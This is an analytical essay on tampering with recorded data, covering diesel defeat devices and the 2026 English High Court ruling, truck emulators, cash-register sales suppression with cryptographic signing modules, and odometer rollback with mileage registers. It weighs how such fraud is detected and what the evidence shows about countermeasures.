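Volkswagen's device was easy to judge because its settings had no use outside the test. Most disputed devices have some engineering purpose, and the hardest to judge are thermal windows, which keep emissions controls at full strength only within a range of temperatures.

Suppose a car recirculates its exhaust fully only when the air is between 17 and 30°C, and the laboratory test is run at 23°C (the figures are invented). At 5°C the car recirculates less and emits more NOx. The manufacturer can argue that this protects the engine, because cold exhaust gas leaves condensation and deposits in the system. But the range includes the test temperature, and many Europeans drive to work on 5°C mornings.

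*Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and Others* (Cockerill, 2026) divides the EU's legal definition of a defeat device into six elements. A defeat device must be an element of design that senses temperature, speed or some other parameter for the purpose of changing how some part of the emissions controls operates, and it must make the controls less effective in conditions that drivers can reasonably expect in normal use. The thermal window in the example senses temperature and weakens the controls. The dispute is over what "purpose" requires and which conditions are normal.

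Lady Justice Cockerill had to decide both questions in an English High Court case brought by about 1.6 million owners of diesel cars. The owners alleged that the cars used roughly 40 kinds of device. Only about seven of these allegedly recognised the test cycle, and none was the same as Volkswagen's.

Both sides took extreme positions. The owners argued that the controls should work almost exactly as they did in the test at any temperature from −15 to 40°C. By that argument, a car that briefly recirculated a fraction of a percentage point less exhaust at −10°C would contain an illegal device. Cockerill observed that this would make all or nearly all cars of the period illegal. Some manufacturers' arguments would have let them do almost anything as long as the car passed its test.

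The High Court's ruling of 10 July 2026 was closer to the manufacturers' position. According to the court's summary of the judgment, *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), a defeat device must sense some feature of the test and operate with the purpose of making the emissions controls work better during it. Having weaker controls outside the test is not enough. Both sides had agreed that the cars did not have to meet the laboratory limits on the road.

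*Lawyers aim to appeal Dieselgate ruling* (Solicitors Journal, 2026) reports that only three of the 20 sample vehicles failed the judge's test: one Mercedes and two from Peugeot-Citroën. The Mercedes device concerned the target temperature of the engine coolant, and a software update removed it in December 2015. The judge doubted that it had much effect on the tested car's NOx emissions, according to Solicitors Journal's *High Court ruling leaves car owners uncertain*. Because the test depends on a device's purpose, it can prohibit one that adds very little pollution while allowing a thermal window that adds a lot.

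The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted the same law more broadly. Cockerill declined to follow several of its Grand Chamber's rulings, so a device that is unlawful in the EU may be lawful in England and Wales. Brexit allowed her to depart from the later rulings. She also concluded that, on a broader reading, more devices would be unlawful, including at least one from each of the four lead manufacturers, but most of the allegations would still fail.

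One reason is that she would count as normal only the conditions that drivers meet commonly and regularly, not every condition they might encounter somewhere in the EU. She would also interpret the exception for engine protection strictly, requiring the device to prevent an immediate risk of damage that makes the car hazardous to drive. That seems to exclude the slow build-up of deposits.

The broader reading suits regulators better, because they can measure a loss of effectiveness but have to infer a purpose from software and documents that the manufacturer holds. But Cockerill found that desktop analysis would usually need support from test data, and that no method for isolating one setting's effect on NOx was entirely satisfactory.

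The High Court refused the owners permission to appeal on 8 October 2026, according to Claims Journal's *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers* (2026). Leigh Day's *Lawyers to appeal Dieselgate trial judgment* (2026) says the owners' lawyers intend to ask the Court of Appeal directly. On the separate question of damages, Law360's *Mercedes Says It Owes Dieselgate Customers Nothing* reports Mercedes's argument that motorists suffered no loss.

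### Emulators on trucks

If a truck's urea tank runs dry, the diagnostics detect the problem, light a warning and eventually limit the engine's power. An operator who wants to save money on urea can prevent this with an exhaust-treatment emulator, which sends the engine computer plausible readings from the pump and the NOx sensors while the truck injects no urea.

The operator saves the cost of the fluid, exhaust treatment repairs and days in the workshop. Fleets have a particular incentive, because an emulator that works in one truck will work in others of the same model. Some operators only want to keep driving with a broken part, and emissions may then rise less because the rest of the system still works.

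DIAS, an EU-funded research project that ran from 2019 to 2022, studied how well tampering products worked. *Status quo of critical tampering techniques* (van den Meiracker and Vermeulen, 2020) describes its early results. The project had bought 34 products, examined them on the bench, and tried a selection on the road in three light vehicles, a heavy vehicle and a mobile machine.

Some of the tampering products tested did nothing, and others triggered fault codes immediately or after a while. The successful ones stopped urea injection or let an owner remove the particulate filter without causing a fault code, a warning light or a loss of power. Most were designed for vehicles one generation behind the latest standard. Tamperers said they needed time to get past new protections, so newer trucks may resist tampering only temporarily.

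Emulators were common for trucks, while car owners more often paid a workshop to reprogram the engine computer. The workshop changes the software and test-drives the car until no warnings appear. One Dutch truck workshop said it paid €30,000 a year for access to a database of software files, which suggests steady demand.

A third method exploits operating limits that the manufacturer included for good engineering reasons. Urea systems inject fluid only under certain conditions, so a device that falsifies a single reading, such as the outside temperature, can make the computer stop the injection. The computer detects no fault because stopping is its normal response to that reading.

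Estimates of how many trucks have been tampered with are poor. Van den Meiracker and Vermeulen cite a 2017 finding that up to 20% of eastern European heavy vehicles on German roads were suspected of tampering, and a January 2018 British government report that 8% of heavy vehicles had a cheat device. They give no sample sizes. The two percentages measure different things, because a suspected truck may only have a broken catalyst. Neither shows how common tampering is unless the trucks were a random sample.

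Even a small share of trucks with defeated emissions controls would matter for air quality. If 5% of trucks each emitted 20 times as much NOx as the others (both figures are invented), the fleet would emit 0.95 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.95 times as much NOx as it should.

### Why the exhaust gave the cheating away

On-board diagnostics check for broken parts. Van den Meiracker and Vermeulen point out that the systems were not designed to detect or report tampering, and each kind of cheating defeats them differently. Volkswagen's computer had no fault to record, because it was running the software as written. An emulator sends false readings to an unmodified computer. Reprogramming can remove the fault checks, and some devices on sale repeatedly erase the fault memory.

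None of this changes what comes out of the tailpipe, which the West Virginia team measured with its own instrument, so its readings did not depend on the car's computer or sensors. The team also drove the car on the road, without the predictable speed profile that Volkswagen's software relied on. The method is a form of reconciliation, since the team compared the car's official laboratory result and clean fault memory with independent evidence.

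Fitting a portable instrument to every truck would take too long, but inspectors can sample the plume behind a passing truck from the roadside or from a following vehicle. The surrounding air dilutes the exhaust by an unknown amount, so the instrument measures NOx relative to carbon dioxide, which the air dilutes equally:

plume ratio = (NOx in plume − NOx in background air) / (CO₂ in plume − CO₂ in background air)

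Because carbon dioxide rises with fuel burned, the ratio indicates how much NOx the truck emits per litre of fuel. A high reading is a good reason to stop the truck, but a cold catalyst or a genuine fault can also produce one, so proving tampering still takes a thorough inspection.

Exhaust measurements had the same limit in the Volkswagen case. They showed that the cars polluted far more on the road than in laboratory tests, but not why. Volkswagen explained the difference only when regulators demanded it. Contag and colleagues later showed that outsiders could find defeat devices by analysing the software, but the researchers already knew what to look for.

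For future vehicles, van den Meiracker and Vermeulen recommend authenticating sensor signals, checking whether readings are plausible, securing the engine software and looking for tampering at periodic inspections. Authentication should stop an emulator that sits between a sensor and the computer. It would do less against another product they describe, a spacer that changes the gas or heat reaching a genuine sensor. The sensor would then send an authentic signal with a false reading, as a tachograph's motion sensor does inside an emulator. An instrument at the tailpipe would still measure the extra pollution.

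## Deleted sales and government-certified cash registers

Cash registers usually receive a true signal. A waiter keys in a meal and the customer pays for it, then the owner deletes the sale after closing time and never declares the money. This is record suppression, in which a recorder captures a true event and someone later removes it or keeps it out of the permanent record. A driver with an emulator has to deceive the tachograph while the truck is moving, but a restaurant owner can wait until the day's sales are over and then choose which ones to hide.

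Failing to ring up a sale is a different fraud, because no register can record a sale that nobody enters. The OECD's *Electronic Sales Suppression* (2013), which draws on tax investigators and auditors from 13 countries, mentions an Australian restaurant that closed its registers at a certain point in the evening. The authorities eventually demanded AUD 8.4 million in tax and penalties.

Owners have a reason to ring up sales they intend to hide. James Ritty invented the cash register in 1879 to stop the staff of his saloon from stealing, and owners still use registers to prevent theft. They want a true record to check their staff against and one showing lower sales for the tax office. Suppression software can provide both, because it can store the original data elsewhere or print the owner a list of what it deleted.

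### Training modes and cancelled sales

Many registers have a training mode, which lets new staff practise without adding to the day's sales. Omitting a trainee's practice entries suppresses nothing, because no sale took place. But if the owner leaves a clerk's login in training mode while the clerk serves paying customers, the register records real sales and omits them from its normal reports. This is suppression even though nobody has deleted anything and the dealer's manual openly describes the feature.

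Cancellations are harder to judge because honest and fraudulent ones look identical in the register's journal. A waiter who enters a steak instead of a soup should cancel the steak, and a properly configured register keeps both the entry and the cancellation. If the customer ate the steak and paid for it, the same cancellation hides a real sale. An auditor therefore has to look for patterns, such as a clerk who cancels far more cash sales than her colleagues. Dealers can also set some registers to leave cancellations out of the journal, which removes this evidence.

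A sensible 2011 amendment to Irish law made it an offence to try to evade tax with software that alters a stored record without preserving both the original and the change. The waiter's correction is clearly legal under this rule.

### How the software keeps the books consistent

*Electronic Tax Fraud* (Ainsworth and Akioka, 2009) distinguishes phantomware, which is hidden in the register's own software, from zappers, which are add-on programs. An owner can carry a zapper on a USB stick and remove it after use, so an inspector may find no suspicious program on the register. The OECD concluded that in most cases the register's supplier had programmed it for fraud. Some suppliers included the software in the register's price, while a zapper could cost around CAD 1,500.

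Simply deleting sales leaves contradictions in the records. The receipt numbers have a gap, the stock records show food leaving the kitchen without a sale, and the drawer contains more cash than the day's total. Suppression software removes them by renumbering the remaining sales and adjusting the stock records and totals. An owner who has taken €1,000 from the drawer can have the program pick sales worth that amount to delete. One Swedish restaurant program replaced expensive dishes with cheaper ones in the records, which left the number of sales unchanged.

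An auditor who sees only the register's own reports will miss the deleted sales. The sales list, stock report and daily total agree because the software calculated them from the same altered data, so their agreement is not evidence that the records are complete. Small deletions also add up without looking strange individually. In 2008, Canada charged the owners of four restaurants over the deletion of nearly 200,000 cash transactions worth CAD 4.6 million, an average of about CAD 23 each.

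Auditors therefore need evidence that the software can't alter, such as supplier invoices. Suppose a restaurant bought 1,000 steaks and reported selling 700 at €25. The 300 missing steaks could represent €7,500 in hidden sales. The owner may blame waste or staff meals, and an owner who also buys meat off the books can avoid the discrepancy.

Comparing a business with its competitors is less reliable. One restaurant reported a cash ratio close to the national norm, but after investigators found the hidden cash, the true ratio was much higher. If many restaurants suppress sales, the norm will be too low.

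The timing of an inspection can help reveal deleted sales. Slovenian inspectors visited shops at the end of the trading day and found three times the usual volume of sales in the shops' systems. Most likely, they arrived before the owners had deleted anything, though a busy day could explain some of the difference.

Forensic searches can also recover deleted sales, but suppliers adapt. In cases from Sweden and Norway, an early program left files containing the original sales. After the manufacturer learned what investigators had found, newer versions removed most traces and could change the files' timestamps. Investigating suppliers may be more productive, because a supplier's client list identifies many users at once. In Canada, undercover officers posed as wealthy foreigners who wanted to open restaurants in Vancouver and negotiated with a developer to buy a zapper, which gave them enough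 evidence for search warrants.

### Numbering and signing each sale

Italy introduced government-specified registers, known as fiscal tills, in 1983. At the end of each day, the register wrote the sales total to a protected memory chip, which manufacturers fixed to the chassis with resin. The resin protected the total only after the register had stored it, so an owner could alter the day's sales first. Later systems secure each sale as it happens:

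1. The register sends the details of the sale to a certified module.
2. The module gives the sale the next number in sequence and records the time.
3. It signs the details with a private key, a secret number stored inside the module. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only the private key can produce one.
4. The module stores the record, and the register prints the signature on the customer's receipt.
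5. An inspector checks the receipt's signature, then compares the receipt with the stored records.

Signatures can also link the sales into a chain. Portugal requires this of its certified register software, which works without a separate module. In simplified form, the signature *S* on sale *n* is:

*Sₙ* = sign(date, number, total, *Sₙ₋₁*)

Each signature depends on the one before, so nobody can remove a sale from the middle of the chain without breaking it. The weak point is whoever holds the key. In Portugal the software developer holds it, which is awkward because suppliers have often helped with the fraud. Belgium planned to put the key on a card issued by its tax administration, so that the module's manufacturer would never know it.

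### Five sales, with the third one missing

Suppose a café makes five sales of €20, €35, €50, €15 and €30, for a total of €150, and the owner wants to hide the third.

| What the owner does | Numbers on record | Declared total | What a check finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | €150 | No fault |
| Deletes sale three | 1, 2, 4, 5 | €100 | A gap at number 3 |
| Deletes it and renumbers the rest | 1, 2, 3, 4 | €100 | Two invalid signatures |
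| Never enters it | 1, 2, 3, 4 | €100 | No fault |

Renumbering fails because the module signed the original numbers. If the owner deletes the fifth sale instead, the remaining numbers run from 1 to 4 without a gap, but the module's counter is still at 5.

An owner who never enters a €50 sale hides as much as one who deletes it, but leaves the record intact. A signing module therefore gives owners a reason to leave sales out instead of deleting them. The owner of a large restaurant can lose money this way, because waiters who handle unrecorded cash can keep some of it. The owner of a one-person stall has no staff and doesn't face this risk.

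A register can also capture a sale without passing it to the module, for example if someone misuses a training mode. The module signs only what it receives, so its records look the same as if nobody had entered the sale.

### Quebec, Sweden and Germany

Quebec and Sweden were using signing devices by the time of the OECD's 2013 report, and the table describes the devices as they were then. Germany has required a technical security device, or TSE, in electronic registers since January 2020, according to D-Trust, which sells one. According to RetailForce's *Detaljer om TSE*, a TSE numbers, timestamps, signs and stores data, and exports it on request.

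| | Quebec's sales recording module | Sweden's control unit | Germany's TSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must use it | Restaurants | Cash-heavy businesses, with exemptions | Businesses with electronic registers |
| Control over the equipment | The tax administration supplies the module | The manufacturer declares the register, which must have some functions and may not have others | The federal information security office certifies the TSE but not the register |
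| How officials get the records | The restaurant sends a periodic report by post or online | An auditor copies the unit's database | The business exports the records for an audit |

Quebec's module makes receipts easiest to check. It prints the signature as a barcode, which an inspector can read with a hand scanner to tell at once whether anyone has altered the contents. Sweden also prints a signature on each receipt. It exempts very small businesses and open-air markets, among others, where the device would probably achieve least because the owner often takes the cash personally.

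Germany's decision not to certify registers leaves the larger gap, because even a perfectly secure TSE can't detect sales that the register never sends it. Sweden's rules do cover the register, but they rely on a declaration by the manufacturer, who may be the one selling the suppression software.

German businesses also keep their own long-term records. D-Trust explains that a TSE can delete its log once the business has exported it to a secure archive, which the business must keep for at least ten years. The signatures make changes to the archive detectable, but an owner can still lose it. An auditor would notice a missing archive much more easily than a missing sale.

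### The German certificate that ran out

On 8 July 2022, the federal information security office (BSI) announced that the certificate for version 1.0 of D-Trust's module would expire on 7 January 2023. Shops that had bought the module therefore had six months before it stopped counting as an approved device. According to RetailForce's *Expiry of the TSE certificate „Bundesdruckerei D-TRUST“*, the module, made by cv cryptovision, did not yet meet the requirements for a follow-on certificate.

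The finance ministry's response was contradictory. BMF's *Übergangsregelung für den Einsatz der TSE Version 1 der Firma cv cryptovision* (2022) told shops to replace the module immediately, but also let them use it until 31 July 2023 if they had bought and installed it before 7 July 2022. BMF (2023) confirmed that shops would not be disadvantaged during that period solely because the certificate was missing. D-Trust says the final deadline was 31 July 2024, so shops could use an uncertified device for nearly 19 months.

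Leniency was reasonable, because the shops had done what the law required and the manufacturer had let them down. But it meant that the certificate had little force once honest businesses depended on the product. An expired certificate means only that the manufacturer had not shown that the device met the current requirements, and does not prove that anyone could forge the module's records.

Certificates for different parts of a device can expire at different times. BSI (2021) lists a certificate for cryptovision's security application, the software part of a TSE's security module, as valid until April 2025. That certificate was issued under Common Criteria, an international standard for independent security testing. fiskaly's *DF Deutsche Fiskal Certificates* shows that cryptovision's hardware received a new BSI certificate in November 2024, almost four months after the final deadline for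 the old module.

### Replacements in 2025 and 2026

Austria had a more serious problem in 2025, because a known security flaw, EUCLeak, affected one type of smartcard that its cash registers use to sign sales. According to *Ablauf der Bescheinigung für RKSV Signaturkarten* (2025), a notice from the Austrian chamber of commerce (WKO), the French certification body declined to renew the certificate for the card's chip because of the flaw. Businesses had to replace the cards before 7 June, less than four weeks after the date of the notice.

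EUCLeak could allow someone with laboratory equipment and physical possession of a chip to extract the chip's private key. A café owner who did this could delete sale three, renumber the others and sign them again. The forged records would pass a signature check but would contradict any original receipts customers had kept.

In Germany, the first hardware TSEs reached their expiry dates in 2025. In *TSE Austausch 2025 und darüber hinaus* (2026), fiskaltrust expects replacements to continue until 2028, because many shops activated their original units in 2021 or later. Routine expiry is less alarming than a flaw, but every replacement costs money and gives someone access to the register.

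Legal changes in Germany were smaller. In October 2025, the finance ministry sent parliament an amendment to the cash register ordinance, mostly to clarify and tidy the rules. The Bundestag's *Zweite Verordnung zur Änderung der Kassensicherungsverordnung* (2025) identifies one burden the amendment was meant to address: taxi firms that had adopted an earlier signing system before 2021 had to notify the tax office whenever they changed vehicles.

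### Did declared sales rise?

Governments report large gains after introducing certified registers. According to a notice for the OECD's follow-up report, reposted by the Brazilian tax institute IBET (2017), VAT collected on sales rose by 20% in Rwanda, VAT revenue rose by 15% in the affected Hungarian sectors, and Quebec recovered about €822 million from restaurants. The report itself, which draws on the experience of 21 countries, also credits the technology with deterring evasion.

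These figures don't isolate the effect of the device. Tax revenue also rises with prices, economic growth and inspections. If sales in Hungary's affected sectors would have grown by 8% anyway (an invented figure), the device and everything introduced with it would account for a rise of about 6.5%, since 1.15 / 1.08 ≈ 1.065. A better test would give some businesses the device, others extra inspections and a third group both, then compare all three with businesses that got neither.

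Inspections can recover a lot of money without a signing device. Sweden carried out about 2,000 audits of cash businesses from 2006 to 2010 and found about €150 million in unpaid tax, or roughly €75,000 per audit. The audited companies had hidden 20–40% of their turnover. The control unit rules took full effect only in 2010, so the units can account for little of the unpaid tax found. In a local British project, auditors took a three-day course on extracting suppressed sales from registers, and 68% of their audits led to tax assessments. As with roadside checks of trucks, neither result shows how common the fraud was.

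### Paying customers to ask for receipts

Customers can catch both frauds in the café example. A customer who insists on a receipt makes it harder for the owner to leave the sale out, and one who later checks the receipt against the tax office's records can discover a deletion. Most customers have no reason to do either, because the tax at stake is not theirs.

In October 2007, the Brazilian state of São Paulo began rewarding customers who had their taxpayer number added to their receipts, a programme studied in *Consumers as Tax Auditors* (Naritomi, 2019). They received a rebate worth about 1% of the purchase on average, and later a ticket in a monthly lottery for every $50 they spent. Customers could use a website to see which receipts shops had reported and complain about missing or incorrect ones.

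Naritomi compared retailers, which sell mainly to the public, with wholesalers, which sell mainly to other businesses. The data covered about 606,000 firms from 2004 to 2011. Reported revenue in the two groups had followed similar trends before the programme, but afterwards retailers' reported revenue rose by 21% relative to wholesalers', averaged over four years. A national business survey showed no such difference in actual sales, which suggests that retailers were declaring more of their sales. The true effect may be larger, because some wholesalers also sell to the public.

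A shop could try to buy a customer's silence with a discount, but that becomes risky when it has many customers. If each of *N* customers has an independent probability *e* of reporting the shop, the probability that at least one does so is:

1 − (1 − *e*)*ᴺ*

If *e* is 0.1% (an invented figure), a shop with 50 customers has about a 5% chance of being reported, while one with 5,000 has a more than 99% chance. The increase was concentrated in sectors where shops served many different customers, which fits this explanation.

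A first consumer complaint also led a firm to report 7% more receipts and 3% more revenue, compared with similar firms that had not yet received one. Only about 1% of consumers complained, but their complaints covered about 20% of firms.

The increase can't have come from the registers themselves, because models that printed timestamps and serial codes were already widespread in São Paulo, and models that sent receipts to the tax office in real time arrived only in 2015. But the programme also required shops to submit every receipt electronically each month, rather than just totals as before. This requirement and the rebates started together, so the 21% is best read as the effect of the whole programme, though Naritomi plausibly argues that the requirement alone should have changed little, because shops could submit only the sales already in their official books.

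The lottery provides cleaner evidence about customers, because chance determined who won. For at least six months afterward, people who won as little as $5 asked for receipts more often than people who had the same odds and lost. Over that period their receipts rose in value by about $16, more than the prize.

Retailers' tax liabilities rose by 25.9%, even though they also claimed more expenses. After the rewards to customers were paid, the state's revenue rose by only 9.3%. Much of the reward money was paid for purchases that shops would have declared anyway.

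## Odometer rollback and mileage registers

An odometer stores a single number, the distance a car has covered since it was new. In a rollback, someone replaces this number with a lower one, and the odometer keeps no trace of the original. The lower number looks plausible, whereas deleting a sale from a cash register's log can leave a gap in the numbering.

*Odometer Fraud*, a page by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, includes both rollback and disconnection in one definition, but they are different frauds. A disconnected odometer doesn't record trips as they happen, like a tachograph with a magnet on its sensor, while someone can roll back an odometer later, when the car is for sale.

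NHTSA's *The Incidence Rate of Odometer Fraud* (2002) describes the typical American case. A trader buys a two- or three-year-old fleet car with high mileage at auction and rolls the odometer back to an average or low figure for the car's age. He cleans the interior, fits new pedals if necessary, and sells it at an inflated price. The new pedals remove one of the few signs of wear that a buyer could compare with the odometer.

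### When a garage replaces the instrument cluster

When a car's display fails at 90,000 km, a garage may fit a new instrument cluster, the unit that contains the gauges and the odometer. If the new cluster starts at zero, the total drops by 90,000 km without any fraud. If the garage writes 90,000 km into it, the garage has rewritten the total, as a fraudster would, but the result is true. The fraud is letting a buyer believe a false total, so neither a lower total nor a rewritten one proves it.

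NHTSA's report includes a 1992 Toyota whose recorded mileage fell from 21,257 in October 1993 to 1,756 in July 1996. Three ownership records were dated the same day in July. Two carried a declaration that 1,756 was not the actual mileage, so NHTSA's reviewers ruled out fraud. Carfax, a commercial database of vehicle histories, had flagged the car because the third record lacked the declaration. The reason for the drop isn't recorded. If a new odometer had started from zero, a buyer could work out from the two readings that the car had covered at least 23,013 miles.

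### Why digital odometers are cheaper to roll back

A mechanical odometer counts with numbered wheels driven by gears. To roll it back, someone has to get behind the dashboard and move the wheels, which takes time and can leave the digits out of line. A digital odometer stores the total in memory, so a rollback only requires writing new data. *Odometer tampering* (Pastori and Vergnani, 2017), a study for the European Parliament, reports that devices for this cost a few hundred euros online and that non-experts can use them. A rollback can add several thousand euros to a car's price, so the first car can cover the price of the device.

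It is less clear whether digital odometers made fraud more common. The newspaper column *Odometer Fraud Is Getting More Commonplace, Thanks to Electronics* (Turpen, 2025) argues that they did. One of its figures, 450,000 American cases a year, can't show a recent increase because NHTSA calculated it in 2002. Rollback was also widespread when most odometers were mechanical. In 1985, Illinois officials traced cars that a large leasing company had sold and found rollbacks in 49.8% of those with a later reading on record.

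The basic weakness of digital storage is that manufacturers can't block every change to the total, because repairers sometimes need to make one. Allowing the number only to rise would stop the simplest rollbacks, but a fraudster could still install an instrument cluster with a lower total. Cars can also store the total in more than one place, but this helps only if the car compares the copies and a fraudster can't change them all.

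Since September 2017, an EU regulation has required manufacturers of new models to "effectively deter reprogramming of the odometer readings". They must include write protection and a systematic strategy against tampering, including in any unit that transmits the reading remotely. The authority that grants type approval (official permission to sell a model) must approve the methods as adequate. Manufacturers can choose the technology, but they can't close the diagnostic port, which some had wanted to do, because independent garages need it for repairs.

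*The European Parliament sets out to end mileage fraud*, a statement by FIA Region I's European motoring clubs, called for performance checks to make sure the protection works on the road. The clubs also pointed out that the regulation did nothing for cars already in use.

### Keeping dated copies outside the car

A mileage register leaves the odometer as vulnerable as before. It collects dated readings from garages and inspection stations over a car's life, and a seller who rewrites the number in the car can't change these copies. Certified cash registers protect their records with a sequence of signatures, while a mileage register relies on other people holding the copies. The check is simple because a car's total should never fall. If *r*(*t*) is the reading at time *t*, then:

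*r*(*t₁*) ≤ *r*(*t₂*) whenever *t₁* is earlier than *t₂*

Here is an invented car whose owner rolls it back just before selling it:

| Date | Who reports the reading | Distance driven | Odometer reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Garage, after a service | 30,000 km | 30,000 km |
| May 2024 | Inspection station | 95,000 km | 95,000 km |
| November 2025 | Garage, after a repair | 140,000 km | 140,000 km |
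| June 2026 | Inspection station, before the sale | 155,000 km | 80,000 km |

A buyer who saw only the odometer would have no reason to doubt the reading of 80,000 km. The register shows a drop of 60,000 km since November. This exposes the rollback but understates it, because the owner removed 75,000 km.

A drop like this still needs an explanation before anyone accuses the seller. The garage may have replaced the instrument cluster, or someone may have mistyped the reading. In NHTSA's sample, one pickup went from 284,334 miles to 28,560 in two weeks, most likely because an inspector left out a digit. Older five-digit odometers also return to zero at 100,000 miles.

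### Rollbacks that a register misses

If the owner had set the odometer to 141,000 km instead, all four readings would rise in order and the register would show nothing wrong. The most that a seller can hide in this way is the distance driven since the last report:

largest hidden distance = true total − last reported reading

For this car, that is 15,000 km. Frequent reports reduce how much an owner can hide. A car that covers 20,000 km a year can hide up to 40,000 km between inspections two years apart, but only about 5,000 km if the manufacturer reports a reading every three months. A register is less effective against an owner who regularly disconnects the odometer, because the readings still rise, but more slowly than the true mileage.

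Rollback before the first report is harder to catch. According to Pastori and Vergnani, 12 of the 27 EU countries at the time did not inspect a new car until four years after registration. A company car that covers 40,000 km a year reaches 160,000 km by then. If the owner rolls the odometer back to 70,000 km just before the inspection, the register's first reading is false, and every later reading is consistent with it.

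Crossing a border creates the same gap, because the new country's register has no earlier readings. When the Netherlands and Slovakia began exchanging data in 2016, they estimated that 37% of the cars Slovakia imported from the Netherlands had manipulated odometers. The Dutch authorities put the rate in their own market at about 1% that year. Traders probably rolled back the odometers for buyers who couldn't see the Dutch readings, though exporters may also have picked cars with high mileage.

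Belgium and the Netherlands have exchanged odometer readings since November 2016. Belgian inspectors assume a rollback if an imported car shows at least 5,000 km less than the latest Dutch reading. By mid-July 2017 they had found 596 such cases among 6,248 vehicles, or 9.5%. Car-Pass, the organisation that runs the Belgian register, had estimated 16.9% for 2015. The figures suggest that rollbacks became less common after the exchange began, but the 2015 figure is uncertain, and Pastori and Vergnani also give it as roughly 20%.

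### Belgium and the Netherlands, before and after

Belgium banned odometer rollback in 2000 and made garages write each reading in a maintenance booklet. The law had little effect, partly because many older cars had no booklet. Before 2006, inspection stations found more than 60,000 cars a year with a lower reading than at the previous inspection. The stations therefore already had dated readings, but sellers didn't have to show them to buyers.

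A Belgian law of 2004 requires garages, tyre companies and others who work on cars to report odometer readings to Car-Pass, and sellers to give buyers a certificate listing them. A buyer who doesn't receive one can cancel the sale and get a full refund. Car-Pass started work in 2006 and detected rollbacks in 8.6% of Belgian-registered cars that year and in 0.2% two years later.

Detected fraud has stayed low since then. The Brussels Times' *Speedometer fraud almost entirely vanishes in Belgium* gives 1,239 cases for 2014, and Car-Pass' *Annual Report* for 2025 gives 1,466, though by then Car-Pass had access to more foreign readings. The 2025 cases were 923 domestic sales (0.12% of all domestic sales) and 543 imports (0.50% of all imports). For nearly half of the imported vehicles, Car-Pass had no earlier reading from the manufacturer or the Dutch authorities. If rollback was as common among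 those vehicles as among the other imports, the true rate for imports was closer to 1%.

The Dutch register started in 1991 as a voluntary scheme run by the car trade and a motoring club. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, estimates that traders or owners had manipulated 13–14% of odometers in the early 1990s and 8–9% just before 2014. In January 2014, reporting readings became compulsory and rollback became an offence. By 2017 the rate was around 1%.

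Neither comparison isolates the effect of the register. In the Netherlands, the ban and the duty to report began on the same day. Both countries ran publicity campaigns, and neither comparison includes a similar country without a register. Car-Pass and RDW were also reporting on their own work, and Car-Pass is funded by selling certificates. Some of the fall may reflect fraud that went undetected, because sellers who know about the register can roll an odometer back to just above the last reported reading.

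The Belgian figures are still good evidence that the register and its certificate reduced fraud. A ban without a certificate had achieved little, so the fall after 2006 is unlikely to be due to the ban alone. Tougher punishment isn't a convincing explanation either, since most of the fall had happened by 2008, when the courts began imposing stiff penalties. Sellers also gain little by rolling an odometer back to just above the last recorded reading when every garage visit adds a new one.

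American evidence supports the same conclusion. A 1986 law required sellers to record the mileage on a vehicle's title, the document that proves ownership, which leaves a dated record of the reading at every sale. In 1992, Pennsylvania officials repeated the Illinois study for one leasing company in the same 23 states and found a rollback rate of 3.91%. They attributed the lower rate to both the law and an increase in prosecutions. Some fraudsters had responded by altering the title, for instance by changing an 8 to a 3, so the true rate may have fallen less than the measured rate.

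### How common rollback is

The European Parliament usually estimates that rollback affects 5–12% of used cars sold within a country, while figures for cars sold across borders run from 30% to 50%. Both ranges come from a 2010 study by the consultancy CRM, which used data from five western European countries. The 5% and 12% are its low and high scenarios, not a margin of error around a measured rate. Car-Pass commissioned the study and has an interest in the problem looking serious. CRM also estimated the annual damage in the EU at €5.6–9.6 billion. *Europe agrees to adopt Belgian Car-Pass system to combat odometer fraud* (newmobility.news, 2025) still used that range.

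National estimates of odometer rollback vary too widely to be conclusive. They include 11.3% for France, 15% for Poland and about a third for Germany, and an investigative book put Italy at 50%. More recently, carVertical, a company that sells vehicle histories, found rollbacks in 5.9% of cars in Estonia and 10.8% in Latvia, according to The Brussels Times' *Belgium keeps 8th spot in Europe's used car market transparency index*. carVertical's figures cover only cars whose histories customers bought, and people may be more likely to check a car they already distrust.

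NHTSA's 2002 estimate is based on a random sample of 10,000 registered vehicles, all 11 years old or less. The agency looked them up in Carfax, which flagged 165 because their recorded mileage had fallen. Four reviewers dismissed 97 of these, for reasons such as typing errors and odometers that had passed 100,000 miles, and kept the other 68.

Carfax can't flag a rollback that leaves the readings rising, so NHTSA tested it on rollbacks that its investigators had already proven. Carfax had histories for 6,692 of these vehicles and flagged only 2,780, or about 42%. If the database misses a share *m* of rollbacks, the correction is:

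estimated cases = flagged cases / (1 − *m*)

NHTSA estimated *m* separately by vehicle age and year, which raised the count from 68 cases to about 171. It then calculated that a vehicle has a 3.47% chance of a rollback in its first 11 years, with an error range of 2.68% to 4.26%. That amounts to about 452,000 cases a year.

The margin of error leaves out some important sources of uncertainty. The reviewers rated 31 of the 68 cases only "possible" fraud, and without them the rate would be roughly 1.9%. Most of the proven rollbacks involved fleet vehicles, and Carfax may miss a different share of frauds by private sellers. The American figure also can't show that fraud is rarer there than in Europe, because it covers 11 years of a vehicle's life, while the Parliament's figure covers sales.

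### The EU's new rules on mileage data

In April 2025, the European Commission proposed EU-wide rules modelled on Car-Pass. Garages would have to report an odometer reading whenever they serviced or repaired a car, and manufacturers would send readings from internet-connected cars every three months. Countries would also have to exchange mileage histories. The European Parliament voted in May 2026 to open negotiations, but wanted garages to report readings only for repairs that take more than an hour, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs seek stricter vehicle checks, greenlight roadside emissions screening*.

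Council of the EU's *Roadworthiness package* (2026) announced that negotiators for the Parliament and the member states had reached a provisional deal on 2 December 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter controls on odometer fraud and modern car systems inspections* reports that the deal requires national databases to store the readings from periodic inspections, as the EU's 2014 rules already did. The deal also gives buyers a right to request a car's mileage history through a simple process at a reasonable cost. Huffingtonpost.gr adds that manufacturers will have to send readings from connected cars regularly.

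The deal appears weaker than Belgium's rules on garages. Belgium requires garages to report readings, which Pastori and Vergnani considered a key reason for its success. The deal requires countries to find additional ways to collect readings, such as allowing repairers to contribute them. For older cars without an internet connection, inspections every two years could remain the main source of readings.

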